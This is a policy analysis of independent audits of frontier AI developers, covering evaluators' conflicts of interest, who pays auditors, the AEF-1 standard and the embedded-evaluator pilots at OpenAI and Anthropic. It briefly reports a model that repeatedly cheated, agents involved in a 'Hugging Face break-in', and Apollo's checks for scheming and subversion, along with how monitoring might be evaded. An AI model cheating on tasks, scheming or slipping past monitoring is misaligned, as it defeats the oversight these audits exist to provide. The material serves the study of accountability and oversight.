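Andrew Freedman of Fathom says the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. Some conflicts of interest are therefore almost inevitable, but some matter much more than others.

Shares in the audited company are the easiest financial tie to measure. If a former OpenAI employee still held the average $1.5 million in stock, a 5% fall in the company's value would cost them $75,000, or about a quarter of METR's lowest advertised technical salary. An audit report that delayed an important release might cause a fall that large, though most reports wouldn't. Former employees often can't sell their shares right away, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, so even someone who wants to remove the conflict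 may be unable to.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. It would make sense to extend these rules to shares in close competitors, since a former OpenAI employee who still holds OpenAI shares could profit from auditing Anthropic too harshly.

Holdings through investment funds are harder to avoid but usually much smaller. An evaluator with $100,000 in a fund that has 5% of its money in Google has a $5,000 stake in the company, and would lose $250 if Google's shares fell by 5%. Accountants may generally keep a small indirect stake, but can't directly own even one share of a company they audit. Their rules also cover shares owned by a spouse. AI evaluators should adopt this rule too, because an evaluator married to an OpenAI engineer could have a larger stake than one who used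 to work there.

People move in both directions between AI companies and evaluators. METR's Beth Barnes came from OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, who spent seven years there before founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits. A former employee may have old loyalties or grievances. An evaluator who hopes to join a company has a more immediate reason to please it, since it can still decide whether to hire them. Koivula and Tlaie compare such evaluators to regulators who take jobs at companies they once oversaw.

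Some donors to evaluation groups also work for AI companies. AVERI has raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include AIUC, which would benefit if more companies wanted AI certification and insurance, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, which may well be true, but many of them probably also own shares in companies that AVERI wants audited.

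The size of a donation matters more than the donor's job. A $50,000 donation would be less than 1% of the money AVERI has raised, while a $2 million donation would be 27%. METR avoids the problem by taking no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free computing power.

### What the remedies cost in expertise

Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of evaluators' jobs, shares and funding. Registers are the least disruptive remedy for conflicts of interest because nobody has to stop working. To protect privacy, a register could record that an evaluator has a close relationship with someone at OpenAI without naming that person.

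Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it and can make bias worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in a 2005 experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. Readers of an AI audit may find it just as hard to judge how much to discount a finding by a former employee of the company.

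Cooling-off periods bar people from certain work for a set time after they change jobs. Suppose an evaluator with 25 technical staff hires five people a year from OpenAI. If new recruits have to stay off OpenAI audits for a year, five people, a fifth of the staff, will be unavailable for those audits at any time. A two-year rule would exclude ten, assuming nobody left. The excluded people would also know the most about OpenAI's current systems, and much of that knowledge would be out of date by the time they could use it.

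Charnock and colleagues describe a waiting period before an evaluator can join a company they assessed or one of its competitors. This would exclude most of the employers who pay highly for the same skills, and could deter talented people from becoming evaluators. It would also be difficult to impose by contract in California, where METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are based, because the state generally doesn't enforce agreements that prevent people from taking another job. The legislature could impose a waiting period by law, but it dropped a 12-month ban from AB 1405 before passing the bill.

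US law generally bars a firm from auditing a company's finances for a year if someone who worked on the audit becomes the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer. A similar rule would be risky in AI, because a developer could disqualify an evaluator that had criticized it by hiring one of the evaluator's researchers as head of safety, and there might be no other evaluator to take over.

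Rotation, in which different people carry out successive assessments, reduces familiarity without restricting anyone's career. However, each new team has to learn how the company's systems work, and the evaluator needs enough staff for at least two teams. Where this isn't possible, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who don't work inside the company review the findings periodically. This takes less time, but the reviewers have to rely on evidence that the embedded team selected.

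Giving experts with conflicts of interest a limited role in an audit preserves more expertise than excluding them. A former Anthropic engineer who still owned shares could tell the audit team which logs to ask for and how to read them, while a lead auditor without shares drew the conclusions. The lead would need enough technical knowledge to notice if the engineer left something out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to justify and prominently disclose any such departure from the normal rules.

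Charnock and colleagues think that banning everyone with previous connections to AI companies would be impractical and undesirable, and that disclosing and managing conflicts of interest is likely to be particularly important. This approach is reasonable for specialists. Lead auditors can meet stricter rules, because six companies need only about six leads at a time but would need dozens of specialists to work under them.

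### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the announcement of its public launch in San Diego, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research institute RAND, among others. The forum planned to release AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, at the event. Several organisations have adopted the standard voluntarily, and some of them helped write it. They know which conditions matter in practice, but they also have a reason to avoid rules they couldn't meet themselves.

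AEF-1 requires that payment not depend on the results and that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It doesn't appear to ban payment by developers. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, asks some companies to pay for their assessments but accepts no funding for others. Brundage and colleagues warn that a fixed fee isn't enough, because an evaluator may still expect favourable findings to bring more work.

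AEF-1 also protects the evaluator's freedom to choose methods. If a developer asked an evaluator to confirm that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests in the developer's own test, the evaluator could write a harder test and decide what counted as a refusal. Without this freedom, a developer could get a favourable result from an honest evaluator by choosing an easy test.

The remaining protections cover the report. As SecureBio applies them, the evaluator controls the analysis and wording. The developer sees the report before publication to identify confidential information, but it can't remove a result for looking bad. If the evaluator leaves something out, it says whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

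AEF-1 also says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up getting only four. NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed all this, so readers can judge how much weight to give the result. Although the standard made the shortage of time visible, it didn't give SecureBio the power to get more time.

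### The open letter of September 2026

In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that goes further. It appears to be the forum's *Minimum conditions for embedding evaluators*, which Charnock and colleagues summarise in very similar terms. Four of the letter's demands directly concern independence.

The letter calls on companies to use evaluators with full editorial control, which matches AEF-1. It also says evaluators should both disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. An evaluator who owned shares in the company could satisfy a disclosure rule by declaring them, but would have to sell them or take a smaller role to meet the letter's standard.

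The signatories also want embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Such a rule would have kept Andersen from earning consulting fees at Enron. It would also seem to rule out Accenture at Anthropic, but Accenture could argue that its business with Anthropic is too small a part of its revenue to count as significant, so the term needs a definition.

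The fourth demand is that companies admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as their own safety staff. This makes it harder to silence criticism by dropping one group, if the others can examine the same questions. OpenAI has four outside assessors, but they have different briefs. If it dropped Apollo Research, the other three wouldn't automatically take over examining whether its models deceive people.

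### Which demands evaluators meet

METR and SecureBio have published enough about their practices for a comparison. Both meet most of the demands that are within their own control.

| Demand | METR | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Pay doesn't depend on the findings | Yes; takes no fees from AI companies | Yes; some developers cover its costs |
| Discloses conflicts of interest | Yes; includes free computing, shared offices and personal relationships | Yes; states its funding in every public report |
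| Mitigates conflicts of interest | Partly; has a policy that balances skills against possible bias | Partly; refuses developers any control over its work |
| Has no other significant business with the developer | Yes, unless free computing counts | Probably; the developer funding it describes is for assessments |
| Controls its public reports | Usually | Yes |

METR's control over its reports has varied. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it confidential information for its Frontier Risk Report and did not require METR to get their approval before publishing it. METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, so it could have refused any change it thought misleading. Still, a company that can edit a summary can propose milder wording for every unfavorable sentence. An evaluator that wants to test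 the company's models again then has to decide which of those changes are worth disputing.

When disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that the developer can't quote a favourable result out of context. It also keeps some test questions private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it has shared, because a gap could reveal that a developer had trained a model on the test.

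Evaluators can't secure the time and access they need by themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. If an evaluator refused any assessment shorter than 20 business days, the developer might hire a less demanding competitor or release the model without an outside test. Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

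## Who pays for an audit

Kokotajlo's proposal to make outside evaluations compulsory does not specify who would pay for them. In financial auditing, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. AI auditing has no standard arrangement. Brundage and colleagues reported in January that assessment groups generally relied on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

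### The argument against auditee-pays

Critics of the model reason roughly as follows:

1. The company chooses its auditor.
2. The auditor wants the company to hire it again.
3. An unfavourable report makes that less likely.
4. Auditors therefore tend to report in the company's favour.

AI companies choose their auditors. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that AI safety claims rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because academics and government institutes also test models.

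Some evaluators want repeat work more than others. An accounting firm may promote a partner for keeping a large client. METR doesn't charge AI companies, so its equivalent of repeat work is access to the next model. The shortage of evaluators weakens the incentive to keep a client, since a good team that lost one could probably find another. But there are only about half a dozen large buyers, so a specialist firm could easily exceed the 10% or 15% limit on the share of fees from one client.

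It is hard to establish whether AI evaluators lose work after writing harsh reports. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the concern with CNBC as a question: "Is my business going to dry up?" A company that disliked a report could choose another evaluator next time without outsiders knowing why. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors when they change their financial auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI auditors would be cheap and would show how often companies switch after a harsh report.

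An auditor can also favour a client without being dishonest. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most of this bias is unconscious, because people who have a reason to reach a conclusion find the evidence for it more convincing.

When companies pay their own auditors, concern for reputation can keep auditors strict only if customers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. Defenders of this arrangement argue that customers should value a strict auditor's approval more, so companies should be willing to pay more for it. But few outsiders can judge an AI audit, and an auditor that overlooks a rare danger may seem competent for years. An auditor can also become known for leniency among the companies that hire auditors.

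Legal liability has similar limits. Contracts often cap what an auditor owes, victims would struggle to link their injury to a test that nobody ran, and the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Auditors also collect their fees years before any lawsuit.

An auditor's incentive to please the company it audits depends more on who chooses the auditor than on who pays. An auditor assigned by a regulator has little reason to please the company, even if the company pays the bill. Having the government pay does not remove the incentive if the auditor hopes the company will choose it again.

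### The experiment in Gujarat

The best test of the argument comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report it to the state regulator. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them, even though the rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

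Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
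- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

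Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked factories under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported under each system with the factories' actual pollution. The table gives some of the results. The standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary between factories, was nearly seven times the legal limit for one common measure of water pollution.

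| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| How far the share of readings within the legal limit was higher in audits than in re-checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How far audits understated pollution on average | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings for airborne particles that re-checkers found there | 19% | 14% |

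The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, partly by changing how firms reported and not only by attracting more honest ones. Some firms audited under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Over the two years, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reformed system.

Factories in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the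 limit. A few extreme readings account for part of the fall, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, although they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

Because most of the changes began together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported then rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that it helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody re-checked their work, and factories would still prefer to hire lenient auditors if re-checks were the only change.

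The failure of Gujarat's old audit system may be as relevant to AI as the success of the new one. The old system had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and a penalty for false reports, much like the licensing measures now under discussion in the United States, but its auditors still routinely misreported.

### What would work with six companies

Central payment at a fixed rate would be the easiest part to copy, because it works as well for six companies as for 473. The rate would have to cover the cost of a thorough audit, or auditors would skimp on the work, as they did in Gujarat.

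Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified auditors. If three firms were qualified to lead audits and conflicts of interest ruled out one of them for OpenAI, the lottery would choose between the other two, and both could expect to audit OpenAI again. A public body could instead match auditors to companies by expertise, which would still take the choice away from the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they would at a frontier AI developer.

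Having inspectors repeat a fifth of the important tests in every audit would be a stronger deterrent than having them repeat 20% of audits. If they repeated 20% of audits, an auditor with two clients a year would face a re-check only about once every two and a half years. Re-checks would also require the company to keep a copy of the exact model the auditor tested, because customers might be using a different one ten days later.

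Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. The researchers in Gujarat could compare two measurements of the same chemical. Two evaluators can compare refusal rates in much the same way, but they have no agreed scale for how well a company governs itself. If their pay depended on matching a second opinion, auditors might hesitate to report an unusual danger that the second team could miss. With only four auditors, the bottom quarter is a single firm, which may rank last only because it audited the most difficult company.

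Better reports may also change companies' behavior less in AI than they did in Gujarat, where the worst polluters had reason to fear the regulator. The White House accord has no penalties, so a company could receive an accurate and alarming report and carry on as before.

Hospitals, banks and other deployers are numerous enough for a similar experiment, but six companies are too few. A regulator that required audits of 1,000 deployers could assign auditors to 500 of them and pay those auditors centrally, then re-check a sample of audits from both groups. This would test the payment model before anyone relied on it for frontier developers.

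### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold securities backed by bundles of mortgages chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 later lost it. That alone doesn't prove that the payment arrangement was to blame, because the agencies also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

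*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, better isolates the effect of payment by using the fact that Moody's began charging bond issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's did. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

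Duflo and colleagues mention two more studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that its surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. An AI audit firm could likewise have people with no responsibility for keeping the client review its conclusions.

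In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their work up front, so that their pay no longer depended on the bank choosing their rating. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to issuers of some complex securities. In the final law, Congress instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never put it into practice.

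### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In February 2001, Arthur Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The following month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped Carl Bass, one of its own accounting experts, from advising on Enron. Bass had objected to some of the company's accounting. Enron paid Andersen for both auditing and consulting, so it's impossible to tell from this case how much harm either fee did.

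Research on financial auditing is mixed on whether being paid by the client biases auditors' findings, though Koivula and Tlaie write that it shows systematic bias. In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that paid their auditors more for services other than auditing showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. The same year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no sign that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. Neither study could test the effect of the auditee-pays model, because all the companies chose and paid their auditors.

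Andersen's collapse also suggests that reputation and liability do not reliably restrain auditors. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had been in business for nearly 90 years. In 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained. The risk of such a collapse had not been enough to make its Houston office stand up to Enron.

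After Enron, Congress gave the job of hiring a listed company's auditor to a committee of independent board members, though the company still pays the auditor. The board committees promised in the White House accord may not meet until a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so managers will probably choose the first auditors.

### The alternatives

The table compares the main sources of money. Some of the arrangements exist only as proposals, so their details could change.

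| Source of money | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited company | The company | The company | The company | In use; Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | AI companies, by agreement | The fund | Proposed |
| Levy | A public or industry body | AI companies, by obligation | The same body | Proposed |
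| Government | Officials | Taxpayers | Officials | Public institutes test some models |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | The insurer | Early use for AI agents |
| Large customers | The customers | The customers | The customers | Apparently no joint audit of a frontier developer |
| Philanthropy | Usually the company, from groups willing to work unpaid | Donors | The company, by ending access | In use; METR works this way |

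#### Pooled funds and levies

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to put money into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, when they wrote, this would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, or $60 million to $300 million for six. Salaries for the 150 people needed to audit six companies twice a year would total about $59 million at the middle of METR's advertised pay range. The lowest total would just cover these salaries, but not computing or other costs.

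Companies can leave a voluntary fund, so a fund that relied on $50 million from one company might hesitate to send that company its toughest auditor. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, start the fund, but they want an independent nonprofit to run it.

Anthropic also favours sharing the cost. It said in its September announcement that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework the company published in June. For now Anthropic pays Accenture directly because, it says, the work is important and urgent. Its draft federal bill would also let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza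 dell'AI*. The bill could be a first step towards pooled funding, but by itself it would still leave auditors hoping for another contract.

A levy is a pooled fund that companies must pay into. Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could pay for a much larger auditing profession. Congress set a precedent when it financed the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, through compulsory fees on listed companies. But a levy normally needs a law, and companies would lobby over its rate and who ran it. Using a levy to pay auditors assigned by a public body would come closest to the Gujarat reform.

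The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. This would be convenient, but an evaluator that lost the clearinghouse's favour could lose its accreditation and income together, so it would need a right of appeal.

#### Government money

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared how nine industries organise audits, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They argue that auditors chosen by the audited company have a reason to be lenient so they are chosen again, while auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work. They want public bodies to take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, and private auditors to handle governance and security under public supervision. Their comparison doesn't measure which system works best.

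Public money has its own drawbacks. Government tenders are slow, budgets change with elections, and a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that delays them. Governments' capacity also varies greatly. Britain's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart had far less.

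#### Insurers and customers

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want accurate audits. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers charge a company less if a credible outsider has assessed its AI. They also point out that early inspection and insurance developed together in Germany, where a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 business owners to found the association that became the first TÜV.

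An insurer's incentive to pay for audits weakens when the possible damage exceeds the policy's limit. An insurer that covers up to $100 million loses the same amount whether an AI system causes $100 million of damage or $10 billion, so it has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish between the two. Insurers therefore have a stronger incentive to pay for audits of ordinary business uses than of catastrophic risks. AIUC's insurance and certification for AI agents are an early example.

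Large customers, such as hospitals and banks, could also pay. A full audit of one developer, at the 500 person-weeks estimated earlier, would cost about $5 million in salaries. No single hospital would spend that, but 1,000 could contribute $5,000 each. But each would do better to let the others pay and then read the report. Rating agencies had a similar problem when they charged investors, who could easily pass the ratings on. Customers would also need the developer's consent to see anything beyond the product they buy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy.

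#### Philanthropy

Donations let evaluators refuse company money but make them dependent on donors. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to one network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its priorities. One of the paper's examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Brundage and colleagues' paper listed Dattani under AIUC.

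Similar criticism has come from the political right. METR refuses company money, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

None of this shows that a donor changed a report. Bak-Coleman also dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "crank claims", and would naturally be suspicious of donors who take them seriously. But shared donors and board members could lead several evaluators to study the same dangers and neglect others, such as discrimination. Evaluators could also be biased against the companies, since donors who fear a catastrophe may be more willing to fund groups that report alarming results. An evaluator could reduce this risk by seeking donors who disagree with one another and publishing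 how much each gives.

### What refusing payment leaves in place

METR told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. METR therefore had no fee to protect by softening its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI couldn't pressure it by delaying payment or canceling a paid contract.

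METR refused a fee, but OpenAI still chose the investigators. OpenAI also dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to a single week of events, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR also relied on AI companies for early access to models and free computing power.

When METR investigates a company without charge, its donors pay for an inquiry into a problem the company caused, and its staff have less time for companies that haven't invited them in. A small evaluator without METR's donors couldn't afford to work for free.

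A paid auditor can have more power than an unpaid one if the law grants it. British companies pay their financial auditors, who have a legal right to see the companies' books at any time and to demand explanations from their staff. METR charged OpenAI nothing and could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

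## Access, embedded evaluators and control over publication

Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to agree on what it can see, who does the work, how long they have and how much can be published. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied two versions of the model, its raw written reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. Because some of this was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

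OpenAI approved a METR post that described repeated cheating by the model, so in this case it allowed unfavorable findings to be published. But readers can't tell whether an earlier draft was harsher, and METR could not have published the post if OpenAI had refused.

### What each kind of access can show

| Kind of access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | The model can do at least this much, and its safeguards fail against these requests | Whether it can do more, or behaves differently outside tests |
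| Reasoning records | Whether the model wrote about cheating or about being in a test | Whether it had reasons it didn't write down |
| Internals (the model's weights and its activity as it runs) | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities; some signs of what the model represents but doesn't write | What the model is aiming at, because the methods are still immature |
| Training data, rewards and intermediate versions | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and when the behaviour first appeared | What the company did about it |
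| Code, logs and monitoring records | Whether safeguards run where the company says they do | Anything the logs didn't capture |
| Documents | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions | Whether staff follow the documents |
| Staff | What the documents omit, and where else to look | Whether the account is true, until other evidence supports it |

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that Apollo is now checking at OpenAI, and argues that any developer must be able to make them confidently to continue safely. Apollo needs the training data and rewards to check that training didn't reward subversion, and the reasoning records and monitoring software to check that subversive reasoning would be detectable. A team that could only question the finished model could learn little about either claim.

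The claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use is probably the hardest to verify. Suppose Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempt. Statisticians have a simple approximation for the highest true rate that would still be consistent with this, at 95% confidence:

**highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of sessions read**

That gives one attempt per 1,000 sessions. If OpenAI's agents had run a million sessions, as many as 1,000 could still contain an attempt. Software can read far more sessions than people can, but the result then depends on whether the software recognises an attempt. If OpenAI picked the sessions, the formula wouldn't apply.

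The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, acknowledges that documents describe how a company intends its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. Staff can often explain the difference. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees tell evaluators what they're missing.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

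Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far an audit relies on the company's word. Take the claim that a company monitors every AI agent its staff use:

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited check of a particular system, and it relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor might try to evade the monitoring on the agents the company presents, but would trust that it had presented all of them.
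- **AAL-2** covers the company more broadly, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements. The auditor might compare the list of agents with access records and question the engineers, but would still trust that the records were genuine.
- **AAL-3** extends to all the relevant systems, processes and risks, and takes less for granted. The auditor might check the records against something harder to falsify, such as the company's use of computing power. A well-organised deception could still succeed.
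- **AAL-4** rules out any deception serious enough to change the conclusion. The auditor would have to establish, for example, that the company had no hidden data centre running other agents.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the highest level reached in current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. For technical and organisational reasons, nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues recommend research and pilots to change this.

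An in-depth examination of one subject is hard to place on this scale. Apollo will see training records at OpenAI that an ordinary AAL-1 auditor might never see, but it will examine only one subject, and OpenAI will decide whom it can interview. It would therefore be wrong to call the result an AAL-2 audit of OpenAI.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators, and Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic says embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

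The table compares the agreement Anthropic announced that month with the four that OpenAI announced in November. It draws on the companies' descriptions and two assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Reinforcement learning, which appears in METR's row, trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

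| Evaluator | Access | Duration | Who approves the people involved | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's Faculty unit, at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | No end date; investment planned over five years | Unclear | Anthropic pays directly | Unclear; Anthropic says no reporting standards exist yet |
| METR, at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear | METR takes no fees from AI companies | Unclear |
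| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and rewards, test results, monitoring systems | Four months, with six people | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential details |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | OpenAI pre-approves the researchers Transluce may consult | Unclear | Public findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
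| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Some public findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be worth more to it than the evaluation fee. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that the two companies would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture could easily afford to lose the evaluation contract, because even if Anthropic spent on it the whole $1 billion that it expects to invest over five years, the fee would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion.

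The two companies also describe their investment differently. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in independent evaluation, whereas Accenture's announcement refers to AI safety in general. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the money will pay for evaluators.

OpenAI's terms give the evaluators some freedom. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Apollo can query unfinished versions of a model and see which behaviour earned rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Few outsiders have had that kind of evidence before.

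The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of outsiders: those who confirm a company's own results, those who test its models by their own methods, and those who only add expertise or capacity. Apollo is mostly testing, while Goodfire is mostly adding capacity. Accenture says its team will work "alongside Anthropic's internal teams", which could mean either testing or adding capacity. A company that calls all of this embedded evaluation should say which kind of work each team is doing.

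### Whether this is employee-like access

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Von Arx points out that no assessor can read Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to one another, and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams.

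The scope is also narrow. In October METR had proposed a broad survey of how an AI company's models misbehave, ideally with access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something "less expansive". thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would be an auditor's main job.

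Two of the assessors have made similar complaints about their access. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December. Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and researchers at Nightingale think it may be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Transluce has said that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

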